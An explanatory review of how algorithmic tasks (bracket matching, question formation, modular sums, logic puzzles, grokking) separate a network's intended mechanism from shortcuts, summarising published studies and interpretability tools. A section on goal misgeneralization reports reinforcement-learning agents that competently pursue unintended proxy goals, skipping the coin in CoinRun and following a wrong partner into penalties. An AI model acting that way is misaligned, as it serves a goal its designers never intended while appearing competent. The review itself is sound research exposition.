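# Using algorithmic tasks to separate learning the intended mechanism from learning a shortcut

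## What does it mean to be right by the wrong mechanism?

In an algorithmic task, an exact rule determines the correct output, so anyone can generate an input and label it without error. Examples include sorting a list, checking that the brackets in a formula match, and adding two numbers and then taking the remainder after division. Ordinary programs already solve these tasks, but researchers train neural networks on them, from examples alone, because the exact rule lets them write down the right procedure and several plausible wrong ones, then test which one a network uses. This check is seldom possible with photographs or everyday prose.

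A network's mechanism is the computation that turns its input into an output. The intended mechanism gives the correct output on every input that the designers want the task to cover. A shortcut gives correct outputs on inputs like the training data but wrong outputs on some other inputs that the task covers. On a test that contains only inputs like the training data, a network that uses a shortcut can score perfectly, so a perfect score doesn't show which mechanism the network uses.

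### Many rules fit the same answers

Any finite list of correct answers fits more than one rule. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* introduces it with the example of someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges, but it fits both one orange with eight apples and two oranges with six apples. The entry also distinguishes choices that further evidence could settle from choices that no possible evidence could settle.

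The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* describes Saul Kripke's version of the problem, which is closer to the case of a network. Suppose a person who has only added numbers smaller than 57 now answers 125 to 68 + 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person used to mean quaddition, which matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise, so every sum in the person's past fits both functions.

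Quaddition is so contrived that a learner might never arrive at anything like it. Rival rules can also be simpler than the intended one, though, and there is less reason to hope that a learner will avoid those. When the existing evidence fits both rules, a further test can usually distinguish them. For example, anyone can give a network 68 and 57 and check its answer.

### Two rules for brackets

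In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 networks to label strings of brackets True or False, and defined two rules that such a network might follow. For a string of length n, o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols.

- EQUAL-COUNT gives True when o(n) = c(n), that is, when the string has as many closing as opening brackets.
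- NESTED gives True when, in addition, o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n, so that no prefix of the string has more closing than opening brackets.

| String | Opening minus closing brackets after each symbol | EQUAL-COUNT | NESTED |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | True | True |
| `(()` | 1, 2, 1 | False | False |
| `))((` | −1, −2, −1, 0 | True | False |

Of the three strings, the rules disagree only on `))((`. EQUAL-COUNT labels it True because its counts are equal, but NESTED labels it False because the running difference drops below zero at the first symbol. A network that has seen only strings like the other two, and labelled them all correctly, could be following either rule. (Li and colleagues used only strings of even length, so `(()` would not occur in their data, but both rules label every string with unequal counts False.) The reverse disagreement cannot happen, because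 every string that satisfies NESTED also satisfies EQUAL-COUNT.

Of the sixteen strings of four brackets, two satisfy both NESTED and EQUAL-COUNT, ten satisfy neither, and four satisfy only EQUAL-COUNT. Correct labels for the twelve strings on which the rules agree leave the other four open. Each open string could be True or False, which doubles the number of possible rules, so 2⁴ = 16 rules fit the twelve labels perfectly. One of them is "equal counts, and the first bracket is an opening one". It gives False on `))((`, as NESTED does, but gives True on `())(`, where NESTED gives False. A single well-chosen string can therefore refute EQUAL-COUNT without establishing NESTED.

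Which rule is the shortcut depends on what the designers wanted. For someone checking computer code, NESTED is the intended rule and EQUAL-COUNT is a shortcut. But a typesetter who only needs to know whether the type case holds enough closing brackets would want EQUAL-COUNT, and a network that had learned NESTED would be the faulty one. The training labels are consistent with both rules. From here on, NESTED is the intended mechanism, as it is when Li and colleagues score their networks.

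### Familiar data, unfamiliar data and data that discriminate

Data are in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise. Held-out data are in-distribution examples that researchers keep out of training. They are the standard test in machine learning, and they catch memorisation, because a network that had only memorised its training strings would do badly on new ones. But in the bracket example the training source yields only strings that satisfy both rules or neither, so a network that counts brackets would do as well on any number of held-out strings as one that checks nesting.

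Telling those two rules apart requires discriminating inputs, meaning inputs on which the candidate mechanisms give different answers. An out-of-distribution input is not always discriminating. If training stops at 40 brackets, a properly nested string of 60 is out-of-distribution, but both rules give True for it. A wrong answer there would point to some trouble with length without showing which rule the model had learned.

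*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts decision rules into nested sets. The largest set contains every rule, including useless ones. Within it are the rules that fit the training data, then those that also work on held-out data, and finally those that keep working when the data change. Shortcuts work on held-out data but fail after the change. In the paper's demonstration, a small network learned to sort pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but was reduced to guessing once the positions no longer matched the categories, because it had learned where the shapes were. Counting white pixels would also have worked on pictures with the original layout, since the moons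 were smaller than the stars.

Training may end in a shortcut for two reasons, which D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) distinguish in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Sometimes the shortcut scores better than the intended mechanism could on data like the training data. They cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink reflected the surgeon's judgment, which may have drawn on facts outside the picture, so a network that ignored it would have been less accurate. In other cases the intended mechanism scores just as well as the alternatives, so training does not favor it. They call this underspecification, meaning that a training procedure can return many predictors with equally strong held-out performance. They found that predictors could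 behave quite differently on specially designed tests even when their training had differed only in the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices.

The bracket task is underspecified. NESTED gives up no accuracy on the training strings, so the labels do not explain why a network learns EQUAL-COUNT instead. This makes the task well suited to studying what other factors lead a network to that rule. It also means that held-out accuracy cannot help choose between two trained networks, a point that *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) makes for machine learning in general. The same paper warns that a model in an underspecified setting may also do well on unfamiliar data by accident. For example, the rule about the first bracket would succeed by accident if `))((` were the only test.

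### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known case of this problem in a system that acts comes from the video game CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play it by reinforcement learning, in which the agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to high reward. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10, and nothing else earned any reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

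The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. "Go to the coin" and "go right" had required the same behaviour throughout training, and moving the coin distinguished between them, as `))((` does between the two rules for brackets.

The agent may also have been heading for the end wall rather than simply going right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by building levels in which the agent could pass through that wall. It reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which fits "go right" and counts against "go to the wall". Yet the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so it had generalized differently from the part that chooses actions. Placing the coin at random in as few as 2% of the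 training levels greatly improved how reliably the agent went for the coin.

The coin had little influence on the agent's behavior in both the original experiment and a later repetition. In the original, the agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found nearly identical rewards whether or not the coin was visible. They infer that their agent mostly hit coins by chance on its way to the end.

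This failure is called goal misgeneralization. A system competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations, even though the feedback in training was correct. The definition excludes failures that come from incompetence or from incorrect feedback.

The clause about feedback excludes a wrongly specified reward. If the designers of CoinRun had given 10 points for reaching the right-hand end, an agent that skipped the coin would have been doing what they rewarded, and the mistake would be theirs. Langosco and colleagues note that an agent that exploits a faulty reward scores highly on that reward, whereas their agent scored poorly on the reward used to train it as soon as the coin moved.

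The word "competent" excludes capability failure, where an agent loses its competence in new situations. In CoinRun this would mean an agent that dies or gets stuck. Shah and colleagues show both kinds of failure in one agent. It had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, and had learned to do so by following an expert partner. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent navigated as skilfully as before but followed that partner and repeatedly incurred penalties. The second outcome is worse than doing nothing, which is the main reason AI safety researchers single it out.

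*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a goal like "go right" a proxy goal. Levels where pursuing the proxy goal can reduce true reward are called "distinguishing" levels, and they are the counterpart of discriminating inputs. The paper treats goal misgeneralization as similar to shortcut learning, but emphasizes shortcuts in what the agent pursues. A bracket classifier, however, takes no actions, and it is far from clear that it pursues anything.

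### Transformers and their training

Most of the networks in this field are transformers, the design that underlies today's language models. A transformer reads its input as a sequence of tokens. In the bracket task, each bracket is a token, and two more tokens mark the start and end of the string. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, then revises these lists in a series of steps called layers.

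Each layer usually contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention head moves information between positions. For each token, a head in these networks gives that token and the ones before it weights that add up to one, then brings in a mixture of their contents in those proportions. The MLP then works on each position separately. *MURANO* (2026) describes both as reading from a shared state and writing their results back into it, so that later parts can build on earlier ones. Activations are the numbers computed inside the network on a particular input. Researchers call a part of the network that carries out an identifiable piece of the computation a circuit.

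Such a network could handle brackets by giving each opening bracket the value +1 and each closing bracket −1. A head at the end marker that spreads its attention evenly over the string then computes an average that is zero exactly when the counts are equal, so EQUAL-COUNT needs only one layer. For NESTED, the same head can also compute an average at every bracket over the symbols so far. This average is negative exactly when that prefix has more closing brackets than opening ones. An MLP layer can flag negative averages, and a head at the end marker in the next layer can detect any flags. A trained network need not work this way, but the sketch shows that NESTED can be computed with the same parts as EQUAL-COUNT and a further step.

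Training starts with random weights, the network's adjustable numbers, and changes them gradually to reduce the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels. Because the loss depends only on the outputs, a perfect counter and a perfect nesting-checker have the same loss on strings where EQUAL-COUNT and NESTED agree, so the loss doesn't favour either one. Other factors can then influence which rule the network learns. The seed fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. Weight decay penalises large weights, so among solutions that fit the data equally well, training tends towards the one with smaller weights, whichever rule it follows.

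### Probes, ablation and activation patching

Discriminating inputs test a mechanism from outside. Three tools look at it from within.

A probe is a small model trained to read some quantity from a network's activations, such as the running difference between the numbers of opening and closing brackets. A successful probe shows that the information is present in readable form, but not that the network uses it. In the hand-built counter, for example, the head computes an average at every bracket, so a probe could tell at each point whether closing brackets outnumbered opening ones so far, even though the answer depends only on the average at the end. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of such methods, notes that researchers commonly use probes to shortlist components for later intervention.

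Ablation is one such intervention. The researcher disables or neutralizes a component, for example by forcing an attention head to spread its attention evenly, and compares the outputs before and after. If the outputs change, the network's answers on the tested inputs depended on that component.

In activation patching, the researcher copies an activation from a run on one input into the same place in a run on another. Suppose a network labels `(())` True and `))((` False. If copying the activations at the end marker from the first run into the second changes the answer to True, those activations carry enough information to determine the answer. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) makes the general point that patching, unlike probing, can establish that an activation matters causally, not merely that it correlates with something.

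*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) applied all three tools to a harder bracket task. Small two-layer networks had to supply the closing bracket that matched the most recent unclosed opening one, out of twenty or more types. Probes could read the nesting depth from the activations, but removing the directions they had used for depth hardly changed accuracy. Blocking the second layer's attention from a closing bracket to its matching partner cut accuracy on widely separated pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a randomly chosen connection. Patching showed that this layer's attention was the decisive step, because copying in correct activations just before it repaired nothing, while copying them in just after it repaired everything.

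When Sharma and colleagues intervened inside the attention computation, they found that the depth and distance directions helped steer attention to the right bracket. An ablation that changes nothing shows only that the network works without a component in that place and on those inputs, so the component may still have a role.

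## How is a task built so that the two mechanisms give different answers?

Once researchers have written down the rival rules, they can easily find inputs on which the rules give different answers. In an algorithmic task, a short program can then generate as many of these inputs as an experiment needs, with correct labels. The networks are usually small and quick to train, so researchers can train a hundred of them and compare. Tasks such as sorting and addition are also so well studied that researchers already know several candidate procedures. Researchers developing a method for reading a network's internals can try it on these tasks first, because they can check its results against a known answer.

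These tasks have drawbacks too. Small networks trained on modular addition can learn to use trigonometry, but there is little reason to expect the same method in networks trained on something else. Minor choices, such as whether a special token marks the end of the input, can make a task much easier or harder to learn. The procedure a programmer would write is often a poor guess at what a network will learn, because transformers are best at doing many simple calculations in parallel.

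### The method, applied to English questions

To turn "the zebra does chuckle" into a question, an English speaker moves the auxiliary verb "does" to the front. Two rules fit this example:

- MOVE-MAIN moves the auxiliary of the main clause.
- MOVE-FIRST moves whichever auxiliary comes first in the sentence.

English follows MOVE-MAIN. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that all children learn the right rule even though they rarely hear a sentence that would distinguish the two. He inferred that humans have an innate bias towards rules based on sentence structure. Other linguists have disputed how rare such sentences are. In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) put neural networks in the situation Chomsky described. Most of their networks were recurrent, meaning that they read a sentence one word at a time and then write out another sentence. A token at the end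 of the input marked whether the network should copy the sentence or turn it into a question.

| Sentence | MOVE-MAIN | MOVE-FIRST |
|---|---|---|
| the newts do see my yak who does fly | do the newts see my yak who does fly? | do the newts see my yak who does fly? |
| your zebras that don't dance do chuckle | do your zebras that don't dance chuckle? | don't your zebras that dance do chuckle? |

In the sentence about newts, the first auxiliary belongs to the main clause, so both rules move it. In the sentence about zebras, the relative clause "that don't dance" comes before the main verb, so the first auxiliary is "don't" but the main clause's auxiliary is "do". The two rules therefore move different words and produce different questions.

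1. List the candidate rules, and block any easy alternatives. McCoy and colleagues varied the position of the main auxiliary so that a network could not succeed by always moving, say, the third word.
2. Train only where the candidates agree. No training question had a relative clause attached to its subject. Sentences of that form did occur in training, but only for copying, so the networks had at least met them before the test.
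3. Test only where the candidates disagree. The researchers left out sentences whose two auxiliaries were the same word. They also left out those with one singular and one plural auxiliary, where a network could have chosen by grammatical number.
4. Train with many seeds. They trained 100 networks of each design. In one design, the share of test questions that began with the main-clause auxiliary ranged from 17% to 90%, although only the seed differed. A single run could have supported either conclusion.
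5. Score each rule separately. The networks seldom wrote out the exact question that either rule predicts, because they cut sentences short or confused similar words. The researchers therefore scored the first word, which is enough to tell the rules apart. In most designs, over 98% of outputs began with one of the two auxiliaries, so a low score for MOVE-MAIN meant a high score for MOVE-FIRST. One design was an exception, and for a network like that a single score is not enough.

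A network might also follow MOVE-FIRST because it cannot learn anything else. To check this, McCoy and colleagues trained two of their designs on data that included sentences where the two rules give different answers. One training set followed MOVE-MAIN and the other followed MOVE-FIRST. Both designs reached 100% first-word accuracy on both sets, so their behavior after ambiguous training reflected a bias towards one rule and not an inability to learn the other.

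Such a bias may be specific to one task. The researchers also trained networks to put sentences like "my zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense, where "swims" agrees with the subject and "swim" agrees with the nearest noun. Some designs that had mostly followed MOVE-MAIN on questions made the verb agree with the nearest noun almost every time. Only a design whose computations were arranged along each sentence's correct parse tree followed sentence structure on both tasks. Other material in the training data can also affect which rule a network learns.

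### When the designer misses a cheaper rule

The method can only distinguish between rules that someone has thought of. *The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026) describes three synthetic tasks in which Dong had overlooked a shortcut. In one, every token followed the intended rule, and the task could be solved by copying a single earlier token. In another, based on a look-up table, the sequences fell into repeating cycles. The third is the best documented.

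In that task, the tokens are numbers from 0 to 63. At some positions, which Dong calls enabled, the token is the sum of the K tokens before it, with the remainder taken after division by 64. A network was supposed to learn to add K numbers. Write s(t) for the token at position t, and suppose that positions t and t − 1 are both enabled:

- s(t) = s(t−1) + s(t−2) + … + s(t−K)
- s(t−1) = s(t−2) + s(t−3) + … + s(t−K−1)

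Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the terms they share and gives s(t) = 2s(t−1) − s(t−K−1). A network can therefore compute s(t) from two earlier tokens, however large K is.

For example, let K be 3 and let the sequence begin 5, 9, 2. If the fourth and fifth positions are both enabled, the fourth token is 5 + 9 + 2 = 16 and the fifth is 9 + 2 + 16 = 27. The shortcut also gives 2 × 16 − 5 = 27 for the fifth. If only the fifth is enabled and the fourth holds 40, the fifth token is 9 + 2 + 40 = 51, but the shortcut gives 2 × 40 − 5 = 75, which is 11 modulo 64.

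Positions that follow a non-enabled one are therefore discriminating inputs. Dong divided accuracy at these positions by accuracy at positions where the shortcut works. The ratio was 0.94 for K = 2, so the networks were really adding. It was 0.11 for K = 3 and 0.03 for K = 4. For K = 4, accuracy at the discriminating positions was 1.5%, about the same as guessing.

The training times had hinted at the shortcut, because networks took longer to learn the task with K = 3 than with K = 4, although a longer sum should be harder. Dong first suspected that the networks were learning partial sums on the way to the full sum, but found none during training in any of eight runs. The shortcut explains the times better, since it takes the same amount of work for every K. With eight runs per setting, the median time was 300 steps for K = 2, 1,738 for K = 3, and between 900 and 1,200 for K from 4 to 6.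 Dong had been using the times to measure how much each extra number adds to the difficulty, and withdrew the results for K = 3 and above. This is one author's work on small networks, but anyone can check the algebra by hand, and the gap in accuracy is too wide to be noise.

Dong now recommends a check in three steps:

1. Search for algebraic identities that relate the answers at nearby positions.
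2. Test at positions where the shortcut and the intended solution disagree, and report both scores instead of an average.
3. Prefer tasks whose design provably excludes such shortcuts.

The third step offers the firmest protection, because the search for identities still depends on the designer's ingenuity, which is what failed in the first place. In Dong's replacement task, the answer is whether the number of ones among K chosen bits is odd or even. Even when all but one of those bits are known, odd and even are equally likely, so no solution that reads fewer than K bits can beat guessing. Gaps between the questions prevent one answer from revealing the next.

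### When random sampling gives the answer away

A task can also leak its answers through the way researchers sample the examples. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, showed this with logic puzzles called SimpleLogic. Each puzzle lists some facts and some if-then rules, and asks whether a given statement follows (True) or not (False). Suppose the only fact is "kind", and the rules are "if kind, then calm" and "if calm and brave, then proud". Then "calm" follows in one step, but "proud" does not, because nothing establishes "brave". The puzzles had 5 to 30 adjectives and needed up to six steps.

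A standard procedure called forward chaining solves all of the puzzles. It starts from the facts, applies every rule whose conditions hold, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. The researchers set the weights of BERT, a 2018 transformer language model, by hand so that each layer after the first carried out one round of this procedure. The hand-built network solved every puzzle of up to ten steps, so if a trained BERT failed on these puzzles, lack of capacity was not the reason.

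They then trained BERT on puzzles sampled in two ways. Rule-priority sampling picks facts and rules at random, then works out the answers. Label-priority sampling first decides which statements will be True, then picks facts and rules that fit. Either method can produce any puzzle in the set. The table gives percent accuracy by the number of steps a puzzle needs.

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
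|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

Training on both kinds together gave high accuracy on both, but accuracy on six-step puzzles fell back to 55% when the puzzles came from a slightly altered version of label-priority sampling.

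Zhang and colleagues traced part of the failure to the number of rules in a puzzle. Adding a rule can make an unprovable statement provable but not the reverse, so puzzles with more rules tend to have more True answers. Among rule-priority puzzles with 80 rules, 93% of the answers were True. The researchers built a balanced training set in which the number of rules no longer predicted the answer for puzzles with up to 80 rules. The accuracy of the network trained on the original set fell from 95.5% to 88.3% when it was tested on six-step puzzles from the balanced set, which indicates that it had been using the cue. Training on the balanced set raised accuracy on six-step label-priority puzzles from 57.3% to 68.1%, which is still poor, so the number of rules was only one cue among several.

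Removing several cues at once quickly increases the number of puzzles needed. Among puzzles with 15 facts, 58 rules and a certain average rule length, 99.1% of the answers were True. Balancing True and False answers for that one combination would mean generating at least 55 times as many puzzles and discarding most of them.

The question-formation data contained no sentence on which the two rules disagreed. In contrast, a large enough SimpleLogic sample would include puzzles on which the cues point to the wrong answer, and correct reasoning would have scored better than BERT did even on familiar data. But a sampling method that can produce every input may very rarely produce those on which the rules disagree. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two rules for comparing binary numbers, "at least as large as" and "larger than". They disagree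 only when the numbers are equal, which happens about once in a million pairs of random 20-digit binary numbers. The paper proves that any learner given fewer than about 524,000 examples (half the reciprocal of that probability) has at least a one-in-four chance of failing to identify one of the two rules. The theorem shows why being able to sample every input is only a weak guarantee that a learner will find the intended rule, though it does not establish that rarity was BERT's problem.

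The hand-built network is also weaker evidence than McCoy and colleagues' check with unambiguous data, because it shows only that suitable weights exist. Training might not find those weights, or even keep them if it started from them. György and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Guy Van den Broeck, who co-wrote the SimpleLogic study, in which a transformer that started with weights that solved a logic problem exactly could lose that exactness when trained further on examples.

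### Later work on the same puzzles

The SimpleLogic result concerns a small, early model that had to answer True or False immediately. *Assessing Logical Reasoning Capabilities of Encoder-Only Transformer Models* (2023) found that training a model of the same general type on SimpleLogic did not improve its performance on other logic datasets. Researchers have since had much more success with networks that write out intermediate steps, though the form of the steps seems to matter.

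Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024), in *Reasoning in Transformers*, reproduced the original failure and then trained a network to write a whole proof before its answer. After training on label-priority puzzles, the network scored 94% on those but still only 81% on rule-priority ones. When a network instead chose one rule at a time, and an ordinary program applied the rule and updated the list of facts, accuracy exceeded 99.8% whichever way the researchers sampled the training and test puzzles. However, the program did part of the reasoning, so the network's task was easier than BERT's.

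György and colleagues got nearly the same accuracy without such a program. Their network wrote out each round of forward chaining, including the updated list of facts. After training on rule-priority puzzles alone, it scored 100% on that kind and 99.9% on label-priority puzzles. Enström and colleagues used a different network, and their whole proofs came from a different procedure, so it is hard to say which change improved accuracy. Restating the facts at every round is a plausible explanation, because each step then depends on a short list that the network has just written.

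Even these networks can fail on another kind of unfamiliar input. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, trained transformers on similar puzzles with written steps, then replaced the names in the puzzles with tokens that had never appeared in training. The networks struggled even though the logic stayed the same. During training, the lists of numbers that represent unused tokens had become almost identical, so the networks could hardly tell one new name from another. Combining more varied names, a component that makes copying easier, and freezing or periodically resetting those lists fixed the problem. A network that confuses two new names may still have learned the right procedure for names it can tell apart, so this failure alone is not evidence of a shortcut.

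Every SimpleLogic puzzle has exactly one correct answer, but there is more than one correct way to reach it. Forward chaining works from the facts towards the question. Backward chaining starts from the question, looks for rules that would establish it, and then tries to establish their conditions. Enström and colleagues used forward chaining to generate their single steps and backward chaining for their whole proofs. Because the two procedures agree on every puzzle, no input can distinguish them, and only evidence from inside a network could show which one it uses. A researcher who fails to find forward chaining in a network therefore cannot conclude that the network has learned a shortcut.

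## Does grokking replace a shortcut with the intended mechanism?

A network can keep changing its mechanism after it has fitted every training example. In grokking, held-out accuracy stays low long after training accuracy reaches 100%, then rises suddenly. The clearest cases are small networks that learn arithmetic. For some of these, researchers have worked out which computation produces the answers after the rise and tracked how it develops during training.

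### Half a table of answers

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to complete tables of operations, much like multiplication tables, with entries of the form a ∘ b = c. Every number was a separate token with no visible digits, so a network could learn how 12 relates to 13 only from the entries that contained them.

In their best-known run, Power and colleagues trained a network on division modulo 97. In this operation, x/y is the number that, when multiplied by y, leaves the same remainder as x after division by 97. For example, 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1. The network trained on a random half of the division table and was tested on the other half. Training accuracy was almost perfect in under 1,000 steps. Held-out accuracy barely improved until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000.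 This run used no weight decay, to show how late generalization can begin. In other runs, weight decay greatly reduced how much data a network needed.

The time to generalize rose quickly as the training data shrank. When the networks trained on 25–30% of a table of the results of combining permutations of five objects, removing 1% of the training data raised the median time to generalize by 40–50%. For the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks memorized the training entries but did not generalize in the time allowed, even when they trained on 95% of the table.

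### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the algorithm that a one-layer transformer had learned for addition modulo 113. The network trained with weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers. It fitted those pairs early but answered the rest correctly only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

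Adding with a remainder is like moving a hand around a clock. On a face with 113 marks, a hand that moves forward 100 marks and then 50 more goes once around and stops at mark 37, which is the remainder of 150. The network does something similar on several circles at once:

1. It turns each number into an angle. For a whole number k, called a frequency, let w = 2πk/113. The network represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle. Raising a by 1 moves the point k marks around the face.
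2. It adds the angles. The attention and MLP layers combine the coordinates according to two trigonometric identities:
   - cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   - sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. It scores every possible answer c by cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). For the right answer, a+b−c is 0 or 113, which is a whole number of turns, so the cosine is 1. For every other c it is less than 1.
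4. It adds up the scores over a few frequencies and outputs the c with the highest total. This network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

With a single frequency, the correct answer would barely outscore some wrong ones. For 100 + 50, frequency 14 gives the wrong answer 45 a score of 0.998, while the correct answer, 37, gets 1. The other four frequencies give 45 scores of −0.990, 0.819, 0.986 and −0.418. If all five count equally, 45 gets a total of about 1.4, and 37 gets 5.

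Nanda and colleagues tested this description in several ways. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss significantly, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. The ablations matter most here, because they show that the network's answers depend on these frequencies. Every network that they trained with weight decay and that generalized used some version of the algorithm, though the frequencies differed. (Later work distinguishes this "Clock" algorithm from a relative called the "Pizza".)

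The test covered every pair the network had not trained on, so the training and held-out pairs together make up the whole task. A network that answers every pair correctly has an intended mechanism, whichever algorithm it uses. Modular addition, set up this way, therefore has no inputs outside these two sets on which a grokked network could fail.

### How the new mechanism grew

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could look for them in saved copies of the network from earlier in training. They used two progress measures, meaning quantities that change smoothly ahead of a sudden change in behavior:

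- Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the output. It falls as the rotation algorithm becomes able to solve the task by itself.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when the key frequencies are missing. It rises as the network's answers to familiar sums come to depend on rotation instead of memory.

Training fell into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Held-out loss |
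|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

During circuit formation, the network still answered the training sums perfectly and the held-out sums badly, but its answers to the training sums depended more and more on rotation. Held-out loss dropped only in the cleanup phase, as weight decay removed what remained of the memorized solution. The network therefore replaced memorization with rotation gradually, even though its held-out answers improved suddenly.

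A practical weakness of these measures is that they require the key frequencies, which researchers learn only from the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes this as the usual procedure for progress measures. Nanda and colleagues write that they cannot predict when the sudden change will come.

The measures may also give little warning. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, adapted them to a task in which a network decides whether two numbers have the same parity. Restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before held-out loss did. In their example run, the network had by then spent thousands of epochs with a perfect training score and held-out accuracy no better than guessing.

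### Why training would abandon memorized answers

Both solutions give perfect answers on the training data, so accuracy on that data doesn't explain why training moves from one to the other. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, note that the loss can keep falling after accuracy reaches 100%, because it also depends on how confident the network is in the right answer. The network becomes more confident by giving that answer a higher score, which usually takes larger weights, but weight decay penalizes large weights. Training therefore tends to strengthen whichever circuit produces the higher score for the same total size of weights, which they call the more efficient circuit. They argue that grokking happens when the generalizing circuit is more efficient than the memorizing one but slower to learn.

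Which circuit is more efficient should depend on the amount of training data. The rotation algorithm already gives the right answer for any new pair, so its weights don't need to grow when pairs are added to the training set. A memorizing circuit has to store each new pair, so it needs larger weights to make equally confident predictions. Memorization should therefore be more efficient on very small training sets and rotation on large ones, with a critical dataset size in between at which the two are equally efficient.

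The researchers tested four predictions of this account on addition modulo 113:

- Memorization gets less efficient as the dataset grows, and generalization does not. To isolate memorization, they trained networks on random labels, which leave nothing else to learn. To isolate generalization, they used large datasets and checked that the output came almost entirely from the trigonometric part. The prediction held, although efficiency varied a lot between seeds.
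- A network that has grokked can go back to memorizing. They trained networks on the full table, then continued training on a small part of it. Below a certain size of that part, held-out accuracy fell sharply, from nearly perfect to nearly zero. They call this ungrokking.
- The size at which ungrokking sets in does not depend on the strength of weight decay. The curves for different strengths almost coincided.
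- Near the critical size, a network may show a late rise to middling accuracy, which they call semi-grokking. At least 6 of 200 runs ended this way, including one at 83%. The theory allows semi-grokking but does not strictly imply it, so this result supports the theory less than the others do.

Ungrokking is the most informative of these results. The network had already learned the intended mechanism, and all its later training labels were correct. It lost the mechanism only because the remaining examples were few enough to memorize easily. Accuracy can also collapse for other reasons. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes networks that grokked and then, with more training, fell back to chance on held-out data while training accuracy stayed perfect.

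The main gap in the account is its reliance on weight decay. Nanda and colleagues' transformers grokked only with weight decay or some other regularization, but Power and colleagues' best-known run used no weight decay. Varma and colleagues accept that this makes their explanation incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent may have a similar but weaker tendency towards efficient circuits, which would explain why grokking takes longer as weight decay gets weaker.

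Lin and Wang found more direct evidence that weight decay controls how soon a network generalizes. They briefly raised or lowered it at different points in the long wait before generalization, then recorded when the network generalized. Early in the wait, the changes had no consistent effect. Later, but still before held-out accuracy had begun to rise, larger increases brought generalization forward and larger decreases delayed it. The pattern appeared in three tasks and 70 original runs. On the odd-or-even task, the overall size of the weights stayed within about 4% of its starting value throughout the wait, so a slow overall shrinking of the weights does not explain the change.

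### An explanation from symmetry

Efficiency might explain why a compact solution wins, but not what form it takes. Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, propose that the form comes from symmetries in the task. Addition has two relevant symmetries: a + b = b + a, and (a + b) + c = a + (b + c). They measure how far a network breaks these symmetries by comparing the probabilities it gives to possible answers when the same sum is written in different ways. They also study distances in graphs, where the length of a shortest path is the sum of the lengths of its parts, and comparisons, where a < b and b < c imply a < c.

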